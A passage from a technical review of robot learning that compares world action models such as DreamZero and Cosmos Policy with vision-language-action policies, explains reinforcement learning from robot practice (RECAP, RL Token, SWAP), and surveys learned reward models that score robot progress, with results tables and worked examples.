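Here z₁ is the recorded data, z₀ is random noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data). The network learns to predict z₁ − z₀. For example, if the recorded data is a single gripper movement of 8 cm, the noise draw is −2 and t = 0.3, the blend is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1. The difference z₁ − z₀ is 10, so following it for the remaining 0.7 of the way gives 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8. To generate new data, the network starts from pure noise and takes a series of steps in the direction it predicts.

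Generation takes several steps because pure noise gives no information about which recording to aim for. If half the recordings move 8 cm to the cup's handle and half move 4 cm to the rim, the best single guess from pure noise is the average, 6 cm, which reaches neither. After a small step, the blend is slightly nearer to one of the two movements, so the next guess shifts toward it.

In joint denoising, the network uses the half-finished video and movements to improve each other at every step. Ye, Ge and colleagues chose it because they expected video and actions to match better when a single network learns both. There is little evidence on which design is better, because most systems differ in several respects at once. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that can generate the video first, the actions first, both together or each separately, all on the same video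 model. With the order fixed as video-first, pretraining on robot video and adapting the model to predict strictly forwards in time raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%, so how the video model is trained can matter a great deal.

### DreamZero

Ye, Ge, Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA started from a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan and added only small networks to process the robot's joint positions and actions. They trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of operators steering the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, through long sequences of chores in 22 homes, restaurants, shops and offices. They also trained a separate version for the single-armed Franka on the public Droid data.

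At each decision, DreamZero outputs 1.6 seconds of video and the matching movements. Once the arm has moved, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors in the video don't accumulate from one decision to the next.

The team compared DreamZero with two VLAs, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots, and for the AgiBot tests they then trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. All tests used rooms and objects that were absent from the training data. The figures are average task progress, which gives credit for partial completion.

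| Test | Best VLA | DreamZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot, ten familiar tasks | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| AgiBot, ten new tasks | 16.3% | 39.5% |
| Franka, twenty new tasks | 33% | 49% |

The new tasks for the AgiBot included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin, and DreamZero reached 85.7% on the hat task. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, so they scored some progress without doing the task. On the Franka, DreamZero fully succeeded in nine of 40 trials (22.5%), against five for GR00T and three for π0.5, a gap that could be due to chance. The AgiBot results are much more reliable, with 80 trials for each model and set of tasks.

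The choice of data probably favoured DreamZero, though. The team collected varied recordings with little repetition, whereas VLAs usually learn from many similar demonstrations of each task. When the team trained every model on a further 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of three tasks, the pretrained VLAs roughly matched DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables and fell behind only at packing fruit.

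Ye, Ge and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and that the arm accurately carried out what the video showed. A five-billion-parameter version, which hallucinated more, made 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, against 50% for the full model under the same shortened training. If this pattern is general, better video generators will improve robots' performance with little extra work. But in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a bottleneck in the step from video to action. Acting on their world model's predicted futures almost never succeeded on unseen tasks, but success rose to 47% when they used a separately trained, frozen inverse dynamics model that describes motion relative to the camera. The predicted futures must therefore have contained enough information for those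 tasks.

Video without action labels also seems to help. The team recorded nine of the new tasks with a different two-armed robot (20 minutes) and with people wearing cameras (12 minutes), and trained DreamZero to predict these videos alongside its usual training. Progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot videos and to 54.3% with the human ones. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so either gain could be due to chance, and the team tested the robot on the same tasks the videos showed. Still, a VLA has no direct way to learn from video without action labels.

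Speed was the main obstacle. A plain implementation took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to about 0.15 seconds, or seven decisions a second, on two NVIDIA GB200 processors. They let the arm finish its previous chunk of movement while the network computed the next, reused calculations between similar denoising steps, and reduced the number of steps from 16 to 4 and then to 1. Going from four steps to one with no other change lowered progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%. Training the network to produce clean actions from a still very noisy video raised it to 74%. Because the actions still work with so little of the video finished, some researchers have asked whether the robot needs to generate video of the future at all when it acts.

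DreamZero still needs far more computing than VLAs, some of which make 20 decisions a second on a consumer graphics card. Its memory covers only about the past six seconds, and the team expects it to have trouble with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

### Cosmos Policy and its value estimate

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, adapts a smaller generator with two billion parameters without changing its architecture. The generator already denoises a sequence of image latents, so the researchers copy the numbers of an action chunk until they fill a block the size of an image latent, insert the block into the sequence and train the network to denoise it with the rest. At run time the policy averages the copies to recover the action chunk.

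The same trick adds to each prediction an estimate of how promising the state at the end of the chunk is. The training target for this value is the run's final score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a discount for each remaining step. With a discount of 0.99, a state 20 steps before a success gets 0.82 and a state 100 steps before it gets 0.37.

As a plain policy, it succeeded in 98.5% of LIBERO episodes and 67.1% of those in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and averaged 93.6% on real two-armed tasks. It can also rank several candidate chunks by these values and execute the best, a method called *best-of-N selection*. Demonstrations alone were poor training data for this because they show almost only successes, so the researchers first trained the predictions further on the policy's own attempts. Selection then raised completion by 12.5 percent on average in two hard real tasks. There is a wider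 dispute about how far learned scores can be trusted to pick the better action.

### How VLAs compare

In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Huawei ran the most careful early comparison. They tested policies on simulated tasks the policies had already learned, changing one thing at a time: the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, or the layout, by adding distracting objects. The benchmarks were LIBERO-Plus, which uses one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which uses two. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the comparisons.

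| Change | π0.5 (two arms) | LingBot-VA (two arms) | π0.5 (one arm) | Cosmos Policy (one arm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Camera | 45.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Starting pose | 27.6 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| Wording | 74.4 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Background | 71.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
| Noise | 64.9 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
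| Layout | 56.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| All changes | 58.6 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 82.2 |

The WAM clearly beat the VLA with two arms but lost narrowly with one. LingBot-VA lost badly when the camera moved, so video pretraining doesn't seem to give much understanding of viewpoint. Other VLAs did far worse than π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, some scoring below 55%. Systems that add some video prediction to a VLA mostly scored in between.

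Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute π0.5's strength to training on a mix of recordings from many robots, web images, captions and planning exercises. Cosmos Policy got within four points of it after training only on demonstrations of the target tasks. They conclude that VLAs can be about as robust as WAMs on some tasks, but need broader robot data and more varied training objectives. This comparison holds for Cosmos Policy, but less obviously for LingBot-VA, which used 16,000 hours of robot data. WAMs also run more slowly. In the same tests, π0.5 needed 63 milliseconds per chunk and Cosmos Policy 390, while LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds with its settings for the two-armed benchmark.

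These tests change how a familiar task looks or begins. Fan's claim concerns new motions, and the study left out DreamZero, the system he had in mind, because retraining it would have cost too much. RoboArena, which ranks policies on open-ended tasks with real Franka arms, provides more direct evidence. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports that in April 2026 DreamZero scored 1750 and π0.5 scored 1622. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale from chess, DreamZero should win about two direct comparisons in three, which is a clear lead but far from enough to make VLAs obsolete. The article concludes that there is "no real winner" so far.

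### Results since the summer of 2026

WAMs have since slightly outperformed π0.5 in simulation. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, without a large stage of pretraining on robot data. But a good video model doesn't guarantee such results. *Faster-WAM* (2026) scores 78.3% on the same benchmark, 26.8 points above Fast-WAM, an earlier policy that starts from the same video model. The researchers attribute the difference to putting more of the policy's capacity into the video network and less into a separate action network.

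VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, has the strongest real-robot result against a VLA. It addresses the failure that Ye, Ge and colleagues described, in which a wrong video leads to a wrong action. Its developers trained Wan to predict whole manipulation events from detailed captions, compressed the denoising into a single step, and added a small network that turns the prediction into movements. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of trials on a real two-armed robot without any training on the tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5, and did better on nine of the ten types of task. It took 0.22 seconds to generate each chunk of actions. On RoboDojo, a hard simulated benchmark with 42 two-armed tasks, VPP2 came first with only 32.26%.

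Some of VPP2's gain comes from how its video model was trained to follow instructions. On LIBERO-OOD, which tests policies outside their training distribution, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that VPP2 scores 63.9%, while Cosmos Policy and two other video-based policies score at most 10.5%. All four were pretrained on video, so that can't explain the gap, which the paper attributes to VPP2's event-by-event prediction and detailed captions.

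NVIDIA's newest generator, Cosmos 3, comes with policies for the Franka arm that output actions and, optionally, a video of what the cameras should see. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that a version with four billion parameters controls the robot at 15 Hz from a computer small enough to mount on it. In the simulated benchmark RoboLab, success rose from 28.1% to 36.8% when the policy started from a version of Cosmos 3 that had also trained on actions from several domains. *Beyond VLAs* credits the architecture, but the experiment varied the pretraining, so the extra action data is the likelier cause. The article includes no success rate on a real robot and no comparison with a VLA.

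Researchers are also adding future prediction to VLAs. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of doing this, and each raised success on both familiar and altered tasks. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a VLA controls the arm, and a separate world model generates an image of the next subgoal, such as the gripper holding the cup. With that image, π0.7 could do some tasks that it had failed when given only the instruction.

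## Learning from the robot's own trials which actions are good

World action models and most VLAs learn their movements mainly from recordings of people steering robots. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says that performance on three tasks levelled off while his team kept collecting such recordings in the same way. He and his colleague Tobi Springenberg conclude that a robot has to practise. The strong form of this position is that a robot needs a reliable estimate of how good its actions are, learned from its own successes and failures, more than it needs to predict the future.

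The main argument is that imitation can at best match the demonstrators, and that it has little use for a failed run, because copying the run would teach the failure. A critic can use both kinds. Suppose a robot grasps the cup cleanly, carries it to the shelf and then knocks it over. The grasp was still good, and a critic can score it as good while scoring the last second as bad. (A world model can also learn from failed runs, as V-JEPA 2-AC did, so this is an advantage over imitation and not over planning.)

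Trials also expose problems that nobody thought of. Springenberg describes a robot that folded cardboard boxes for chocolates. A new shipment of flat sheets had bad perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot put two on the table at once. A simulator would probably have supplied one sheet at a time.

Hausman is less absolute about world models. He sees them and reinforcement learning as two ways to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. A world model generates the alternative, such as a video of the robot picking up the cup by the rim. A critic compares what happened with what usually happens, without needing images of the future. Hausman says it is not yet clear which is better, and that the company is exploring both.

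### RECAP, step by step

Amin and colleagues call their method RECAP, and the VLA they train with it π\*0.6. They first apply most of the method to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They then specialise the model for one task, starting with demonstrations of that task, and improve it as follows.

1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. A person marks each run as a success or a failure, and in some runs an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
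2. The reward is −1 for every step, much as in the earlier cup example, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. The researchers scale the return by the length of the task's longest run, so that it lies between −1 and 0.
3. A value network with 670 million parameters learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It assigns a probability to each of 201 bins between −1 and 0, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return. The value V is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.
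4. For each moment of each run, the researchers compute the advantage over the next 50 steps, which is one second.
5. They reduce it to a yes/no indicator. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the moment gets the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get "positive".
6. The policy trains on all the data by ordinary imitation, with this text as an extra input. Training leaves the text out 30% of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it.
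7. At run time, the robot receives the text "Advantage: positive".

The bins let the network represent two very different outcomes. If half the runs from an awkward grip finish quickly, with a return of −0.2, and half fail, with a return of −1, the network can put half its probability on each return. The value is then the average, −0.6, although no run had that return.

Suppose the longest run of a task takes 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The value is −0.40 now and −0.30 after 50 steps, and those 50 steps cost 50/1,000 = 0.05. The advantage is

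A = −0.05 + (−0.30) − (−0.40) = +0.05

In 50 steps, the robot cut its expected remaining time by 100 steps, so it is 50 steps, or one second, ahead of its usual pace. This moment counts as positive with a threshold of 0.02 but negative with a threshold of 0.08. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so they raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive.

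Marking every correction as positive assumes that the expert always does the right thing. Amin and colleagues concede that taking over mid-run is disruptive, that experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They rely on corrections for large mistakes. The espresso robot, for example, had been tamping coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. According to Springenberg, 30 to 50 corrected runs were enough to teach it to tamp gently.

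### Why asking for good actions gives better ones

Write π(a|o) for the policy that produced the data, and "good" for the positive label. The improvement follows in two lines:

π(a | o, good) = π(a | o) · P(good | o, a) / P(good | o)

average A under π(a | o, good) = average A under π + Cov(A, P(good | o, a)) / P(good | o)

The first line is Bayes' rule. Asking for "good" multiplies the old probability of each action by how often that action earns the label, then rescales. The second line substitutes this into the average advantage. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. Actions with a higher advantage earn the label more often, so the covariance can't be negative and the average advantage can't fall. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy whose average advantage is at least as high as the old policy's in every situation also has at least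 as high a return overall.

In the earlier cup example, the old probabilities were 0.6 for grasping the body, 0.3 for the rim and 0.1 for the handle, and the advantages were 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If these grasps get the positive label 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, multiplying each old probability by its label rate gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum, 0.36, gives new probabilities of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. The average advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

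The robot can go further by raising the label factor to a power. With a power of 2, the handle's probability becomes 0.45 and the average advantage 0.26. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) links policy improvement to *guidance*, a technique that makes image generators follow a prompt more closely. In its experiments, stronger guidance reliably improved performance on tasks with a fixed set of recordings. On real robots, however, Amin and colleagues mostly use a power of 1, and otherwise moderate values of about 1.5 to 2.5, because strong guidance pushed actions to the edge of what the policy had learned and made some motions too aggressive.

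The argument requires the label to track the true advantage, so a critic that often scores bad actions as good can make the policy worse. The guaranteed improvement is over π, the mixture of all behavior in the data, including that of the human demonstrators and all earlier versions of the policy. The new policy may therefore not improve on the latest version.

The reweighting formula described earlier, used in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, gives bad actions very little weight, so a large share of the data barely affects training. RECAP instead trains on bad actions at full weight, as examples of what "negative" means.

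### What the robots achieved

The researchers measured *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, which combines reliability and speed. They compared it with the throughput of the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task and time limit | The robot's own runs | Change in throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | more than doubled |
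| Varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | more than doubled |
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | two rounds of 300 without corrections | up about 50% |
| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | two rounds of 600 without corrections and 360 with | about doubled |

On the espresso and varied-laundry tasks, failures fell by about half. The final policies succeeded in over 90% of runs on every task except varied laundry, which was tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On the box task, throughput dropped after the first round of practice and rose only after the second.

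The T-shirt experiment is the clearest test of the position, because nobody corrected the robot. The robot's success rate was already close to the maximum, and most of the gain was in speed, which demonstrations had failed to provide.

Two other ways of using the same data did much worse on T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but folded slowly. PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly towards actions with a high advantage, was stable only with very small updates and improved the policy little. So it matters how a policy uses a critic, as well as how good the critic is. However, none of the baselines simply imitated the robot's successful runs, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the moment-by-moment value estimates add to the success labels that people supplied.

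The researchers also tried to correct one fault, the robot's tendency to fold a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this result came from practice alone, but the appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the experts' corrections contributed.

Outside the measured trials, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Most robot videos don't show whether a robot stays reliable for hours. Hausman points out that anyone can keep filming until they get a perfect take.

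### A simple critic and a sharper one

RECAP's value function learns from the returns that followed each moment, a *Monte Carlo* estimate, so it averages over all the behavior in the data. Suppose earlier versions of the policy dropped the cup half the time on the way to the shelf, and the latest version almost never does. The estimated value of a secure grip will reflect both, so it will be too low for the latest version, and the labels on the grasps that led to that grip will be less accurate.

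An *off-policy* critic avoids this. Like the critic in TD-MPC2, it learns from short pieces of old runs. Its training target includes its own estimate of what follows if the *current* policy acts next, so it can use old data to evaluate the robot's current behaviour. But because the critic learns from its own estimates, its errors can compound. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is "less optimal than a more classic off-policy Q-function estimator". They chose it because it was simple and highly reliable, and still gave large gains over imitation.

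This critic can detect trouble early. Springenberg describes the robot trying to lock the portafilter (the handled basket of ground coffee) into the espresso machine. The predicted value dropped 30 to 40 steps before the failure, when he could not yet see from the video that the angle was wrong. He adds that the value function improved as the team trained it on more tasks.

Physical Intelligence has since used an off-policy critic too, on a smaller scale. In Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, the VLA π0.6 stays frozen. A small network compresses its internal features into a single vector, the "RL token", and learns to do so by making the original features recoverable from that vector. A small critic and a small actor take this vector as input, along with either the robot's joint positions or the position and orientation of its grippers, depending on the task. The actor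 also receives the VLA's proposed chunk ã, and outputs its own version a of the first fifth of a second. It trains to maximise

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the robot's situation and β sets how strongly the actor stays near the proposal. Setting β to zero hurt performance more than any other change. Without it, the actor has to search all possible movements with only the critic to guide it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. They applied it only to the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the success rate for screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest phases up to three times faster.

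The Ethernet result is the best evidence that a robot can outperform its demonstrations through practice. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every expert demonstration. The frozen VLA often approached the port, backed off and tried again, while the small trained actor pushed the connector in with one movement. When the connector caught, the actor wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done. Training the VLA further on the experts' corrections gave a similar success rate but much slower insertions. People still had to judge each run, step in when needed, and decide when the actor should take over.

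Neither kind of critic helps with good actions that the robot never tries. RECAP's exploration depends on the policy's randomness and on people's corrections, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in simulation with a different VLA and training method. As training went on, the robot's runs became more alike and its performance levelled off too early. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 runs worked as well as training on all of them, and far better than training on 512 ordinary runs.

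Their remedy groups the demonstrations into a few styles and tells the policy which style to try in each run. On four real tasks, with 20 practice runs per task in each round, its success rate averaged 6.25 percentage points above that of a baseline similar to RECAP. That is about one extra success in 20 trials and could easily be due to chance, so the simulated result is stronger evidence.

### What came after RECAP

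RECAP produces a specialist for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reports a single general model that matches the success rates of the π\*0.6 specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, sometimes with higher throughput. The general model learned partly from the specialists' runs.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) replaces the yes/no indicator with text that gives the length of the run, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake in the current segment. The model trains on demonstrations, failures and earlier models' attempts, all with these descriptions. At run time, the text specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fastest 15% of recorded runs. Leaving out either the descriptions or the earlier models' attempts lowered performance on all four tasks, mostly in throughput.

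So the general model kept RECAP's main idea, which is to train on everything with a description of how good it was and then ask for the best. The descriptions now come from human annotators and timing instead of a critic, although a critic helped train the specialists whose runs π0.7 imitates. The experiment doesn't isolate the specialists' contribution because it removed all of the earlier models' attempts together. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can train them further on their own data.

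### Steering a frozen policy

A critic can also improve a policy's choices without training the policy. V-GPS, an early version from *Steering Your Generalists* (2024), uses best-of-N selection, with a separate value function scoring the policy's proposals. It works even without access to the policy's internals, as long as the proposals vary. But it adds computing time to every decision, and its benefits were limited for unseen objects and instructions because the value function had learned from only two types of robot.

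Best-of-N selection can't improve on the best proposal in the batch. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, instead use the critic while the policy is still denoising its action chunk. At each of ten steps, the half-finished chunk implies an estimate â of the finished one. The critic scores â, and its gradient ∇Q gives the change of movement that would raise the score fastest. The system then adjusts the direction v that the policy has just predicted:

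v_guided = v − clip(∇Q) / 2

In this system v points from the action towards the noise, so subtracting the gradient moves the chunk towards a higher score. The clip function limits the size of this change.

The frozen policy is SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters that the researchers had trained on 40 demonstrations per task. They ran it 40 times on each task and trained a separate critic, with about 2.7 million parameters, on the results. Their training method, *implicit Q-learning*, never has to score actions absent from the data. It learns a value V for each situation, weighting errors by 0.7 when V is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. If half the recorded actions in a situation lead to 0 and half to 1, V settles at 0.7, above the average of 0.5. The critic's target is the reward plus the discounted V of the next situation, so it leans towards what the better recorded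 actions can achieve.

Across six real tasks, such as moving a stapler into a box or stacking boxes, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, with 240 trials for each version and gains on every task. With altered lighting or a distracting object, the success rate on three of the tasks rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

The gain depends on the critic giving the right direction. Pushes of the same size in random directions lowered success on three tasks to 13.3 points below the unguided policy. With a critic that did not receive the camera images, success on two tasks was 21.3 points below the unguided policy, even though the VLA still received them. In a separate test on one task, the critic's scores separated successful from failed runs only weakly at the start of a run but almost perfectly at the end.

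The corrections averaged only 3 to 5% of the typical difference between two chunks that the policy might produce in the same situation. Changes this small had surprisingly large effects, both good and bad. Perhaps the tasks depend on fine positioning, and small corrections add up over a run.

A critic can also choose among whole policies. *SWAP* (Das, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot three VLAs from Physical Intelligence (π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST). After each action chunk, a critic estimates the long-run success of handing control to each VLA, and the highest-scoring one produces the next chunk. The critic learned from 180 recorded runs, half of them failures, using implicit Q-learning.

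| Real Franka arm, three tasks | Success in 30 trials |
| --- | --- |
| π0 alone | 40.0% |
| π0.5 alone | 43.3% |
| π0-FAST alone | 63.3% |
| Random choice at each chunk | 66.7% |
| SWAP | 96.7% |

In the successful runs, SWAP also needed 28% fewer steps than π0-FAST alone. Random switching did about as well as the best single policy, probably because another policy soon took over when one stalled. Most of the gain came from the critic's choices. In one run, the critic picked π0-FAST to move through free space, π0.5 to grasp a marker, π0.5 again to recover after the robot dropped it, and π0-FAST to carry it to the bowl. With unfamiliar distracting objects on the table, SWAP succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 35% for the best single policy.

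The results were worse in simulation, where Das and colleagues gave SWAP five policies and tested it on altered versions of familiar tasks from LIBERO-Plus. SWAP succeeded in 62.7% of runs, while the best policy alone reached 80.8%. The critic had learned that π0 was the strongest of the five, which was true on the original tasks, but π0 ranked fourth on the altered ones. Removing π0 raised SWAP's success rate to 70.7%, still ten points below the best policy.

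## General-purpose reward models that judge robot behaviour

A robot can improve through practice only if it finds out how each attempt went. In the RECAP experiments, a person marked every run as a success or a failure. Engineers can instead write a reward function by hand, but a function for shelving cups won't work for folding shirts. Naively written rewards can also conflict with the desired behaviour, as Jeon, Heim and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. Some researchers therefore think the main thing missing is a reward model that can judge any robot on any task. *RoboReward*, from Stanford and Berkeley, calls reward modelling a "key bottleneck" for reinforcement learning on real robots.

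The argument is strongest at scale, because marking 400 espresso runs is little work compared with carrying them out, but marking a whole fleet's runs on thousands of tasks would be a lot of work. A verdict at the end of a run also doesn't show whether a particular action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Most general reward models therefore estimate *progress*, the share of the task completed so far.

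### Asking a vision-language model

The simplest design uses an existing model without further training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a robot video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. They defined progress at frame t of an expert's T-frame video as t/T, so the middle frame counts as 50%.

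When the model saw the frames in order, it tended to output steadily rising progress percentages for every video, however badly the robot had done. GVL shuffles the frames so that the model has to examine each one. GVL also marks the first frame as the starting point, because many videos are equally plausible backwards, such as a drawer opening, which looks like a drawer closing when reversed.

Ma and colleagues scored GVL's predictions by *value-order correlation*, the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the order is perfect and −1 if it is reversed. This let them test GVL on 1,000 recordings from 50 datasets without labelling any of them. But a program that outputs the frame number would score 1 on every video without using the images.

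GVL worked much less well with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understood the videos but were bad at writing down numbers. Their method shows the model the video up to time t, with a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

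r_t = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If that probability rises from 0.05 when the gripper closes on the cup to 0.60 when the cup stands on the shelf, the score rises from −3.0 to −0.5.

The evaluation used 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. With the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, the method had a value-order correlation of 0.87, against 0.22 for GVL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, at 0.57 against the method's 0.43, perhaps because Google's interface requires the question to be in a chat format.

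So the open model had the relevant knowledge, but asking for a percentage was a poor way to get it. Nearly all the demonstrations in these tests were successful, so the tests give little evidence that the model can recognise failure, which a judge must also do. Zhang and colleagues describe scores from untrained models as a "semantic prior" (a prior only in the loose sense) rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

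### Training on scored outcomes

RoboReward trains a model to score whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). It adopted this scale after comparing different kinds of learned reward for training robots in simulation. Learned progress scores, whether continuous or on five levels, worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while learned success-or-failure labels worked much worse.

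Failures to train on were hard to find because almost all public robot recordings are successful demonstrations. The team made failures from successes in two ways. *Counterfactual relabelling* keeps the video but changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". *Clipping* ends the video early, so it shows the instruction only partly carried out. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose score did not fit the video. The team also added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people had already scored policies' attempts.

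The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A person checked every example, and the team discarded those whose score the video did not justify. The team ran 22 models on the test set and measured the average distance between the predicted and true scores.

| Model | Average error | Error on RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
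| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. An error of 0.665 could mean that the model is one level off in two episodes out of three, or that it gives a 5 to a complete failure in one episode out of six. The second kind of error would do far more harm to a robot that learns from the scores. Accuracy also varied widely between laboratories' recordings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another.

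Without the relabelled and clipped examples, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, it stayed about the same (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). The team concludes that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow to train a general judge. Another reason for the gap is that the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made by the same relabelling and clipping as the training data.

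Robots seem to learn better from more accurate reward models. In simulation, the team saved reward models at different stages of training and had robots practise three tasks with each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's eventual success was 0.83. The team then repeated the experiment on a real WidowX arm. The learning method, DSRL, leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns which starting noise leads it to good actions.

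| Judge during practice | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task probably isn't. The ranking matches the benchmark's, though two learned judges are too few to establish a link between benchmark scores and results on real robots.

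### Comparing attempts

A failed run has no obvious progress label. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, people may disagree about what percentage of the task is complete at each moment, but they will easily agree that a run in which the cup reached the shelf was better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on such comparisons.

Their model learns three things together. It estimates progress in each frame of a successful demonstration, with t/T as the label. It also learns to tell whether the task is complete, and which of two videos follows the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

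- a successful and a less successful run with the same instruction
- runs of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a demonstration and a partly rewound copy of it, in which the cup travels back towards the table

None of these comparisons needs new human labels. Both videos in a comparison have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. During practice, the model needs only one video and outputs progress and a success verdict for each frame.

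Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on over a million runs from 21 types of robot and tested it on 976 new runs from three institutions. They measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
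| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The value-order correlation barely changed, so it is nearly useless for measuring whether a judge can tell good runs from bad ones. On the same runs, τ was 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.13 for TOPReward.

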